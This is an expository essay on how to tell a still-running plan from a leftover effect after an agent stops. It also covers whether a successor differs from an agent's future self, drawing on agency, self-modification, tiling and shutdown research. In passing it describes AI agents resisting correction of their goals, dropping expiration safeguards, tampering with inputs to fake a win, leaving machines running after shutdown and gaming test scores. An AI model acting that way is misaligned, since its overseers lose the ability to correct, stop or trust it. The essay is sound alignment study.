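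## How can an after-effect be told from a plan still being pursued?

If a shirt is still folded a week after the laundry robot's expiration date, we can't tell from that alone whether anything is working to keep it folded. To find out, someone could unfold the shirt and see whether it gets folded again, or block the usual way of folding it and see whether it gets folded another way. Researchers trying to define optimisation and agency have turned both ideas into tests.

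### The disturbance test

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and still does so if something pushes it off course on the way. A configuration is the complete physical arrangement of the system. In symbols, let *B* be the basin, *T* the target set, and φ_t(*x*) the configuration that the system reaches from *x* after time *t*. Then

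$$T\subset B,\qquad T\text{ is much smaller than }B,\qquad \varphi_t(x)\to T\ \text{ for every }x\in B$$

The test is to move the system from *x* to another configuration *x′* and see whether it recovers, which it does if *x′* is still in *B*. Since every real machine eventually runs down, Flint suggests that the definition could also include a time limit, counting a system if it keeps heading for its target up to a stated time.

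One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program takes a different route and still arrives at 1.41421. A satellite doesn't recover this way, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap may keep water in a bottle for years, but it doesn't qualify either. The target set (all the water inside) is no smaller than the basin of states that lead to it, and a drop that gets out doesn't go back in.

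But a ball in a valley also passes this test, because gravity returns it to the bottom after a push up the slope. A ball that someone leaves on a hillside is still only an after-effect, however reliably it rolls. Flint compares the ball alone with a ball moved by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone will stop there, while a capable robot will lift it over. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, measured by how many kinds of push the system recovers from and how large they can be. So passing the test tells us little about an expired agent until we know which pushes the system recovered from.

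### The intervention test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

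Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change goes left. It also goes left if the cheese's probabilities stay the same but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

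Kenton and colleagues separate the value that a variable takes from the *mechanism* that produces the value. Which way the mouse goes on one occasion is a value. Its rule for choosing is a mechanism, and so are the slipperiness of the ice and the odds on the cheese. The test is whether changing another mechanism changes the decision rule:

$$P\big(\tilde D\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde W=w,\;Y=y)\big)\;\neq\;P\big(\tilde D\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde W=w',\;Y=y)\big)$$

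Here *D̃* is the decision rule, *W̃* is the mechanism that the experimenter changes from *w* to *w′*, and *Y* is everything else, which the experimenter holds fixed. The word "do" means that the experimenter sets these quantities instead of just observing them.

Further experiments show what the system's goal is. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position was only a means to the cheese. In general, a variable counts as a goal if the decision rule responds to changes in that variable's mechanism even when the variable no longer affects anything downstream, and stops responding when the system's actions have no effects. Kenton and colleagues prove that, with enough of these experiments, a procedure can recover which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which belong to the same agent. The proof assumes, among other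 things, that agents respond optimally.

The system also needs a chance to learn about the change. Over many rounds of the same game, the mouse might adjust its rule based on earlier rounds. But if the ice changed for only one round, without warning, even a clever mouse would go the wrong way. A tester who breaks something and leaves after five minutes may therefore mistake a planner for a fixed controller.

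### Judging from a record

Interfering with a system may be impossible, for example if all that remains is a log of what it did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a method that needs only the log. They compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. As a *device*, it follows a table of reactions to its inputs. As an *agent*, it pursues some goal, possibly with mistakes. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

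$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{log})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where *M*_g is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over many possible goals, and *M*_d is their probability averaged over many possible tables of reactions.

Orseau and colleagues compared two explanations for the movements of a triangle on a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a device, which reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, or an agent, whose goal is to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was over 100 million times as likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as likely. The agent explanation was also more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned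 and went to a different one. The device explanation was more likely at first, but the agent explanation became far more likely once they allowed for agents that occasionally change their goal. The same allowance could help to show whether a system's goal changed at its expiration date, if a log covers that date.

The method doesn't show whether anything is planning now. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, which can choose strong moves without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at go", is short, so the agent description is the better one. It would also be the better description of a good enough stored plan.

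Kenton and colleagues also object that if a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already so simple that describing a goal can't make the description shorter. They point out that because the method uses only what a system actually did, it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about sorting agents from non-agents by finding a task at which their behaviour is optimal, since there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

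### A room kept at 20°C

Suppose an agent's goal was to keep a room at 20°C, and it has now expired. It is 5°C outside. The room loses 50 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, so it needs 750 watts to stay at 20°C. It has an electric heater that can give up to 2,000 watts. Consider what happens if the agent left only one of these:

- insulation, with the heater off;
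- a thermostat that controls the heater;
- a planning program with sensors, a bank account and the ability to order a new heater;
- a letter asking people to keep the room warm.

A tester opens a window, which doubles the heat loss. In separate trials, the tester breaks the heater or makes it cool the room when it is on.

With only insulation, the room cools slowly from 20°C, or faster if the window is open. Closing the window doesn't bring the lost heat back. Breaking or reversing the heater changes nothing because the heater is already off. Like the bottle cap, the insulation holds something in but doesn't replace what escapes, so the warmth is an after-effect.

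But suppose the agent had also left the heater running at a constant 750 watts. The room settles at the outside temperature plus the heater's power divided by the heat loss per degree, which is 5 + 750/50 = 20°C. With the window open it settles at 5 + 750/100 = 12.5°C, and after someone closes the window it returns to 20°C. The room therefore passes a disturbance test, as the ball in the valley does. But if the outside temperature falls to 0°C, the room settles at 15°C and stays there. Nothing in the room compares its temperature with 20°C, so this is still an after-effect.

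The thermostat does make that comparison. With the window open, it raises the heat to 1,500 watts and holds 20°C, and it copes with the frost too. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps calling for heat while the room falls to 5°C. The reversed heater is worse, because when the room drops just below 20°C, the thermostat switches on the heater, which cools the room, so the thermostat leaves it on. Kenton and colleagues use almost this example, a heater that starts to cool, and conclude that an existing thermostat isn't an agent because it won't adapt.

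Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Orseau and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, put the thermostat on the "knife edge", because "heat if it is cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are equally simple descriptions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a delegated system but not a delegated agent, because it only compares the temperature with a setting. Whichever view is right, the thermostat the expired agent left is a stored plan, because it steers towards 20°C by a method it can't replace.

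The planning program can respond to all three changes. If the heater breaks, the program orders another. If the heater is reversed, the program detects that the temperature falls each time the heater runs, so it switches the heater off and buys a replacement. The letter has no effect unless someone reads it, but its readers may do everything the program can and may also borrow a heater from a neighbor.

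| What the agent left | Window open | Heater broken | Heater reversed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation, heater off | Cools faster, and doesn't recover | No difference | No difference | After-effect |
| Heater at a constant 750 watts | 12.5°C, then 20°C after someone closes the window | Falls to 5°C | Falls below 5°C | After-effect |
| Thermostat | Holds 20°C | Falls to 5°C | Falls below 5°C | Stored plan |
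| Planning program | Holds 20°C | Orders a heater | Switches it off and orders another | Continued planning |
| Letter | Readers may close the window | Readers may replace it | Readers may unplug it | The letter is a stored plan, and its readers do the planning |

(How far the readers' own decision to comply breaks their link with the agent is a separate problem.)

Opening the window distinguishes the insulation from the thermostat, and reversing the heater distinguishes the thermostat from the planning program. The tester should interfere with the room or the heater but leave the computer alone. Flint notes that a robot that can cope with almost anything that happens to a vase may stop working if a single bit in its memory flips. Similarly, cutting the planning program's power would make the room go cold, but that wouldn't show that the program hadn't been planning.

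A planner can also fail because it lacks the means to act. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that outside constraints can stop a system from doing what it otherwise would. If the bank has frozen the program's account, the program can't buy a heater, and an observer who watches only the room may mistake the program for a thermostat.

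### A large table of prepared responses

The agent might have foreseen that the heater could fail. Before its expiration date, it could have added a rule telling the thermostat to switch the heater off and order a new one if the room gets colder for ten minutes while the heater is on. The thermostat would then handle the reversed heater without any reasoning. With enough such rules, a stored plan could pass any test its maker had thought of.

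At the extreme, it could be a *lookup table*, a list that pairs every possible input with a response. Such a table gets large quickly. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each give 10 billion situations, and if the response also depends on the previous readings there are 10²⁰. Even so, a finite number of tests can't rule a table out. As Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, points out, a table can reproduce any finite list of inputs and outputs. But it has to grow as the list grows, and a program that calculates its answers doesn't. If a system gives *k* correct outputs to *k* inputs and no two of these strings are the same, then a table containing them all needs at least

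$$2k\log_2(2k)\ \text{bits}$$

A program of 10,000 bits that passes 502 of these tests can't be just a table.

This argument is weaker for a heating controller. One of Harwood's readers noted that a program might first simplify its input by calculation and then look up the answer. Harwood agreed that the number of different *outputs* then limits what one can rule out, and a heating controller may have only a few. Showing that a program isn't a lookup table also doesn't show that it plans. A thermostat could use a formula to calculate how much power to use and would still be unable to correct the temperature if the heater cooled the room.

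The planning program's code, like the table, stays the same after the date, and the program could be described as a single fixed rule that goes from everything it has ever sensed to its next action. The mouse example suggests telling the two apart by comparing the rule a system follows in one round with the rule it follows in a later one. If each day is a round, the ordinary thermostat has the same rule every day, which is to switch on below 20°C. The planning program has that rule on Monday, but by Wednesday, after someone has reversed the heater, its rule is never to switch on. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy produced by reinforcement learning will not *in general* be an agent once training has ended, because it no longer adapts. A program that can still learn from what happened earlier in the same task may be an exception.

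A big enough table could imitate this change of rule too, but only if its maker had prepared for it. An expiration date helps the tester, because the agent can't have prepared specifically for anything it couldn't foresee by that date. The tester could test the system with a heater that uses a new kind of plug, or a shop that has changed how it takes orders. A prepared response might still work by luck or because it was very general. For example, "Buy the cheapest heater on sale" is a fixed instruction, but the shop's search engine will find heaters that didn't exist when the agent wrote it. The shop is then doing some of the work of finding new ways to reach the goal, so the border between a stored plan and planning isn't sharp.

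### When others keep the room warm

Suppose that after the expiration date a landlord lets the room to holidaymakers who pay only if it is warm. She closes the window, replaces the broken heater and unplugs the reversed one. She passes both tests for pursuing a room temperature of 20°C, but she keeps the room warm to earn the rent.

Kenton and colleagues' test for goals can show whether a landlord keeps a room warm for its own sake or for the rent. If she lets the room go cold once she is guaranteed the same rent at any temperature, warmth was only a means. But the tester's model has to include rent. If it leaves out an agent's real goal and includes one of that goal's causes, the procedure labels the cause as the goal, and the landlord appears to value warmth for its own sake. A test can also miss a real goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) warns that its own score can be misleadingly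 low if a policy aims at something nobody measured, and that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that it is absent.

Some researchers conclude that there is no answer independent of the observer's choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively at all. It is therefore unwise to say that a system "is still pursuing the plan" without naming the variables the claim depends on. Narrower claims are less of a problem, since people with different theories of agency can check and agree on whether, for example, the thing controlling the heater would change its methods if the heater started to cool the room.

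Flatmates who had always wanted the room at 20°C are a harder case than the landlord, because they now do what the agent did and have the same goal. They would keep the room warm even if nobody paid them, so cutting links doesn't expose another motive. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fails for agents that share a goal. In their example, a person and a robot assistant have the same utility, and the procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions to one of them. It could also treat the flatmates and the planning program as one agent, or the flatmates and the expired agent if the model covered the time before the expiration date.

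### Where the steering came from

No test of present behaviour can distinguish the flatmates from a planner that the agent left, because the difference lies in the past. The planner is steering towards 20°C because the agent had that goal, but the flatmates would be doing so anyway. Another intervention can show this difference, although it usually has to be a thought experiment. Suppose the agent had wanted the room at 17°C. The planner would now be aiming for 17°C, and the agent would have asked for 17°C in its letter, but the flatmates and the landlord would still be keeping the room at 20°C.

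A plan is still being pursued only if some process is still finding means to a goal, and that goal has a history connecting it to the agent's. Origin alone isn't enough. An agent that wanted 17°C might have put in thinner insulation, so the insulation depends on the agent's goal too, but it isn't steering anything. If origin were enough, every lasting effect of the agent's work would be part of a continuing plan. Present steering isn't enough either, because then the flatmates would be carrying out the plan of an agent they may never have heard of.

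Whether the agent's plan is still being pursued depends on who made the arrangement, not on the motive of whoever carries it out. Suppose the agent had signed a ten-year contract with a heating company and paid in advance. The company would keep the room warm for money, as the landlord does. But if the agent had wanted 17°C, the contract would have specified 17°C and the company would be providing that. Unlike the landlord, the company is carrying out an arrangement that the agent made.

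The comparison has to consider what controls the temperature as well as the temperature itself. Suppose the planning program keeps the room at 20°C, and the flatmates would correct any other temperature. If the agent had wanted 17°C, the room would still be at 20°C, but only because the flatmates kept overruling the program. Someone who checked only the temperature would wrongly conclude that the agent's goal had made no difference. It is also not enough to find out whether someone can give the program a new target today. Flint calls this *retargetability* and measures it by whether a tiny change, such as altering a few memory cells, makes the system pursue a different target. That may help to locate the present goal, but it doesn't show who set it.

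The history of a device also explains how its classification can change at the date while the device stays the same. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, because designers who knew that the heater would cool the room would have built the thermostat differently. Before its date, the expired agent played the designer's part, and if the heater had reversed, it could have rewired the thermostat. A minute after the date, the thermostat has the same wires and the same setting, but nothing will rewire it. It has gone from being part of a planning system to being a stored plan. If the agent left a planning program that supervises the thermostat, the larger system is still planning. (Whether a successor keeps the goal it receives is a further question.)

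### Stopping an agent doesn't stop what it set going

In *Abortable plans*, a short entry on an AI safety wiki, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines people telling an AI to paint a car pink. The AI starts by building tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. When the people press a shutdown button, the AI switches off or suspends itself and takes no further action, as it should, but the machines it has already made may keep painting. If they follow fixed instructions, they are carrying out a stored plan. If they can find other paint when the pink runs out, planning continues too.

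An agent whose goal is a warm room may halt exactly on time, but a heater it ordered an hour earlier will still arrive on Thursday.

An *abortable* plan is one that people can readily stop, leaving very little net effect on the world. An AI with an abort button would have built its painting machines so that a single instruction could make them all quietly destroy themselves, with very little further action by the AI. Yudkowsky's condition applies to the unfinished plan and the abort procedure together, so the procedure must not cause much disruption itself. In the room example, turning off the planning program and cancelling the heater would probably qualify, but tearing the insulation out of the walls might not.

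The agent has to prepare for this before it stops. It could give the planning program a shutdown command and order the heater from a shop that allows cancellations, but it can't add either safeguard after the date. It also has to account for things it didn't make itself. In Yudkowsky's example, the abort instruction must also destroy the copies that the first painting machines built, because otherwise those copies would carry on.

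## Is a successor any different from the agent's own future self?

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that for an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the world it acts on, there is no deep difference between leaving a task to its future self and handing it to a successor. For example, a laundry robot that still has shirts to fold at 10:08 can leave them to itself at 10:09 or hand them to a second robot. Most people would call the first carrying on and the second delegating.

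They contrast it with a "dualistic" agent, which stands outside its world like a person playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, but nothing in the game can rewire his brain. Much of the theory of AI describes agents of this kind. AIXI, for example, is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. The laundry robot's program, however, is stored on a memory chip in the same room as the shirts. At 10:08 the robot can affect what that chip will hold at 10:09, just as it can affect what the second robot's chip will hold.

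Demski and Garrabrant treat learning, rewriting one's own code and building a successor as one problem, which they call *robust delegation*. In each case, an agent wants something more capable than itself to pursue its goals. The first agent decides exactly what comes next, but the later agent is much more intelligent, so each has all the power in a different sense.

On this view, treating the choice of a successor as a separate problem means returning to the dualistic picture, in which the agent stays fixed and only other machines need checking. Garrabrant says a successor and a future self feel so different because people find it much easier to change over time than to clone themselves and change the clone. He doesn't think that difference is fundamental. For a program, it can be as small as whether the new version overwrites the old file or gets a new name.

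### When the environment computes the next program

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), had already put a similar idea into an equation, which they reached in stages. They begin with a self-modifying agent, whose program chooses both an action and the program that will run at the next step. They then let the program only *propose* its replacement, while the environment determines what actually runs. At 10:09 the robot may propose to go on folding, but if its owner has installed an update, the chip will hold something else at 10:10. Finally, they let the environment do the computing as well, since the robot's processor is also part of the world. Separate symbols for actions and observations are then unnecessary, and the value of a history becomes

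$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step *t*, and π_{<t} is its earlier contents. The environment produces π_t with probability ρ, *u* is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight of step *t*. The best agent is the initial program, up to some maximum length, that gives the highest *V*. The environment computes everything after that. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write the initial program exercise genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

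The equation has no term for a successor. If a timer wipes the robot's chip at 10:10, the next π is blank. Whether π also includes the second robot in the hallway depends on where the modeller draws the boundary, and Orseau and Ring do not specify where. They suggest treating π, after the first step, as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function assigns value to.

One of Orseau and Ring's examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells. Its utility is 1 at every step for which a certain pattern, its "heart", survives, even if the heart drifts out of the original square. If the utility function instead rewards every live cell on the grid, the window covers the whole world and no boundary remains. Orseau and Ring say their framework lets people discuss questions such as "Who is the agent?"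 and what it means for an agent to live or die, but they don't answer these questions.

### Three ways to value a changed goal

If the next program is just another outcome, an agent needs some way to compare possible next programs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three. They imagine a program that plays chess by typing its moves. It finds a bug that lets it type a command instead, and the command replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on which utility function it applies to later events, and on which policy it expects to choose its later actions:

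$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}+\gamma V_t^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

*Q* is the value of an action, which may include changing the agent itself. *u*_t is the present utility function, and *u*_{t+1} is the one the agent will have after the change. π is the present policy, and π_{t+1} is the policy that will act next. The subscript on *V* means the agent still judges by *u*_t.

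Suppose the laundry robot has ten steps left, earns 0.6 units for each step of folding and doesn't discount future utility. It can enter a command that would set its utility to 1 at every step. It would then have no reason to fold and would stand still, though it can fold during the step when it enters the command.

| Value function | Goal unchanged | Goal changed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Change it |
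| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Leave it |

The hedonistic robot judges the future by the goal it will have then. The ignorant robot uses its present goal but assumes that its present policy will continue, so changing its goal appears to make no difference, and it may damage itself by accident. The realistic robot foresees that it would stand still for nine steps and judges that outcome by its present goal of folding laundry.

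Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. If a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions according to its *original* utility function. This is because a future self with a different goal would serve the agent's present goal less well, so the agent never chooses to become it. The argument doesn't require the next policy to run on the same chip, so it applies equally if the robot switches off and a second robot takes over.

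The theorem preserves the goal and little else. A realistic agent may replace every line of its code with something faster. It may also drop safeguards that aren't part of its utility function, such as an expiration date that exists only as a timer on its circuit board. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that *quantilisers* have no special reason to build other quantilisers. These agents limit how hard they optimise by choosing at random from, say, the best 1% of a trusted set of actions.

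Designers also don't always want the agent to keep its goal. If they wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the goal to change as the agent learned more, it may turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. The agent may also still tamper with its inputs. Although the chess program wouldn't rewrite its utility function, the theorem doesn't rule out that it would rewrite the chessboard software to report a win.

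### Small errors over many steps

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption and get a much less reassuring result. Let each choice fall short of the best one by at most ε. After *t* steps in which the agent could modify itself, the value it loses from then on can be as large as

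$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most the agent can lose, which is 10 units when γ is 0.9. If ε is also 0.01, the agent can lose 0.026 units by step 10, about 1.9 by step 51, and all 10 by step 67.

Discounting causes the growth. A loss of 1.9 units fifty steps ahead counts for less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a modification that causes it. After those fifty steps, the loss is the full 1.9 units and the modified agent is making the decisions. Weaker discounting slows the growth. With γ at 0.99, the same ε takes more than 900 steps to grow into a total loss.

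An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does better. If its utility function is off by 0.01 and γ is 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 units however long it runs, because it never accepts a change that scores lower on its nearly correct utility function. Slightly wrong beliefs about the world and a slightly wrong discount factor also cause losses that don't grow with time.

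These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this badly. But these cases weaken the idea that a short expiration date prevents drift. A robot that runs for ten steps and stops has little time to go wrong. If it hands over to a second robot, which hands over to a third, each handover counts as one more modification in the model, and the possible loss keeps growing.

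Tětek and colleagues had to treat the agent as dualistic and give it special actions for changing itself in order to do the mathematics. They note that it may not be possible to define which of an embedded agent's actions count as self-modification.

### What the first agent has to prove

An agent might ask for more than a good expected result and demand proof that its successor is safe. The successor would then demand the same of its own successor. When an agent creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, and these do the same in turn, researchers say that it *tiles*, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains. Suppose the laundry robot acts only when it has proved, within some formal system *S*, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a second robot that follows the same rule. Its reasoning would go like this:

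1. The second robot takes an action only if it has proved in *S* that the action is safe.
2. So for anything the second robot does, *S* contains a proof that it is safe.
3. Whatever *S* proves is true.
4. So anything the second robot does is safe, and the first robot may build it.

The trouble is in the third step. The first robot has to prove that step within *S*, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, prevents it. Write □*P* for "*S* proves *P*". The theorem is

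$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

If *S* can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then *S* can prove *P* itself. So if *S* could prove step three for every claim, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and could then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove step three only for claims that it can prove anyway. The robot would have to prove in advance that each thing the second robot might do is safe, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

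*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a certain sentence. The machine builds an assistant whose only job is to look for a proof of that sentence. The assistant uses the same logic as the machine and reports that it has found a proof. The machine then knows that a proof exists, but it can't conclude that the sentence is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

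The machine has the same problem with itself, and Weaver writes that it "cannot even trust itself". It may have a short proof that a proof of the sentence exists, while the proof itself is too long to write out. This fits Demski and Garrabrant's view well, because the obstacle is the same for an assistant's conclusions and the machine's own future ones.

In both cases, a designer could just tell the machine to accept "this sentence is provable" as permission to act. Weaver points out that this isn't enough, because the machine might prove that *either* the sentence is true *or* it is provable, without proving which. Both possibilities ought to permit the action, but neither rule covers the combination. He proposes calling a sentence "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification, and constructs systems that can prove all their own theorems assertible. These systems avoid contradiction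 partly because they don't include the general principle that whatever is assertible is true.

Another option is to give the successor a weaker logic. If *S* consists of a weaker system plus the statement that everything the weaker system proves is true, then the first robot can trust a second one that uses the weaker system. For the second robot to trust a third in the same way, the third must use a still weaker system. A designer who wants exactly three generations could start two levels above the third robot's system, but a line with no planned end would run out of levels.

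*Vingean reflection* is the attempt to give an agent good reason to trust that its successor or future self will use its intelligence for the agent's goals, even though the agent can't predict exactly what it will do. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, someone driving to a new city plans the route but not every step, and relies on their later self for the rest. But an agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning runs into Löb's theorem and becomes inconsistent, while one that trusts its future self for no reason can put a task off forever, because there is always a later self to do it.

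An expiration date helps with the second failure. If the robot's last step is at 10:09 and it leaves no successor, it can't put off the folding past then. But if the robot and every successor can always build another, each of them can put off the folding again.

### Successors on trial

The results on Vingean reflection that Demski and Garrabrant reported in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. More recent work mostly drops the demand for proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They work with versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses how it will react to every possible observation before it makes any. Stuart Armstrong had noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities, but he hadn't shown that such agents do tile.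 A contributor to the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post about tiling research, said they had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because the probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions less suspicious.

The 2025 result assumes, among other things, that the agent knows which action its future self will judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience* allows for an error of up to ε in this knowledge and finds that no self-modification then looks better than staying the same by more than ε. This is compatible with the exponential losses that Tětek and colleagues found, because the bound applies to how attractive a self-modification looks at the time, while they add up the damage from a long series of modifications. *Tiling Without Omniscience* also notes that the error is a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

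Demski has since moved to a model with two reasoners of limited computing power, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other, according to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS. In this model, humanity is the agent deciding whether to trust a successor.

Developers usually test a new version rather than prove anything about it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a "gate", an automatic check that must always reach a decision about whether one program should replace another. The replacement could be a code patch, a new prompt or a newly trained model, and the mathematics is the same for all of them. They prove that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. To do so, they construct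 a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result still holds if the gate can make random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

A gate can still be safe if it is allowed to miss improvements. A gate that rejects every candidate, for instance, never lets in a bad successor. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees return if the gate runs each candidate for a limited time and chooses from a finite list, but then they apply only to the score on the limited test. In one of their constructions, every update in a chain raises the test score and lowers the true score. Similarly, if a laundry robot picked its successors by how tidy the pile looked after ten minutes, each generation could stack the shirts more neatly but leave them damper.

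In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues examine a related problem in coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems chose which version to develop further by its score on a programming benchmark, assuming that a better programmer would also produce better later versions. Wang and colleagues find that the versions with the best scores don't necessarily produce the best successors. An agent that cares about its whole line of successors should therefore not choose a version based only on its own score.

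### Which copies count

The cases so far involve one program replacing another, but a program can also leave several versions of itself running at once. Even a realistic agent then has to decide which of them its objective refers to. *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) models a world with many "slots", each of which can hold an agent. At any step, the environment can delete an agent or copy it into another slot. An agent's future in a one-slot world is whatever happens next in that slot, but with several slots, "the agent's future" has more than one reasonable definition, and each gives a different value function.

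The companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014), considers two choices. In the first, an agent decides whether to let the environment copy it into a second slot. In the second, it faces the same decision but knows that one of the two copies will be deleted once both exist, which makes the procedure a kind of teleportation. Orseau concludes that the agent's decision depends on what it believes its future will be, which in turn depends on how its value function is defined.

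The laundry robot example can illustrate this with the same numbers as its earlier decision about building a successor, though the ways of counting here are simpler than Orseau's definitions. As before, building the second body takes two of the robot's ten steps, and that body folds laundry for twenty steps after step ten. This time, it has a copy of the robot's program and memory. The old body either keeps going for those twenty steps too or stops at step ten, and building the copy doesn't affect which happens. There is enough laundry for both bodies.

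| What counts after step ten | Old body keeps going: no copy / copy | Old body stops: no copy / copy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old body's folding | 30 / 28 | 10 / 8 |
| The average over the bodies | 30 / 28 | 10 / 18 |
| All folding by any copy | 30 / 48 | 10 / 28 |

A robot that counts only its old body as its future self never makes a copy. One that counts every copy always does, and one that averages over the bodies makes a copy only if its old body is about to stop. All three have the same program, memory and preference for folded shirts, and can predict exactly what each body will do. They differ in which bodies they count as their future, and no further fact about the machines would settle which robot is right.

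Orseau and Ring's window works the same way, with the utility function marking out the part of the world that matters. Everitt and colleagues can say whether a later program still serves the original goal without saying whether it is still the original agent. These theories give conditions under which goals carry over. Who counts as the same agent is something that the objective, or the person who writes the model, has to specify. (Philosophers have offered accounts of identity that don't depend on anyone's objective.)

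### Reasons to favour the future self

Even if the difference isn't fundamental, it may be large in practice. Demski and Garrabrant themselves say that an agent faces the problem of *value loading*, getting the right goals into an agent, more directly when it builds another agent than when it relies on its future self. The first agent may not be able to write out exactly what it wants, and strong optimisation tends to magnify small differences between what it wrote and what it meant. If the robot keeps running, its goals stay in its memory and nobody has to write them out.

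Suppose a year of complaints has taught the robot to hang up its owner's black jeans and never to fold the flatmate's jumpers in half. At 10:09 it will still know this. A new robot from another maker would have to learn it from the first robot's description, which might leave out the jumpers. This is one reason some researchers prefer *intelligence amplification*, which means trying to make an existing agent more capable while keeping its values, instead of building a new one from scratch.

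An agent also usually knows more about its future self than about a stranger, because the two run the same code and the agent has a long record of its own behaviour. Because of Löb's theorem, it can't use this knowledge to prove in general that its later conclusions are true, but it can still have good evidence about what it will do.

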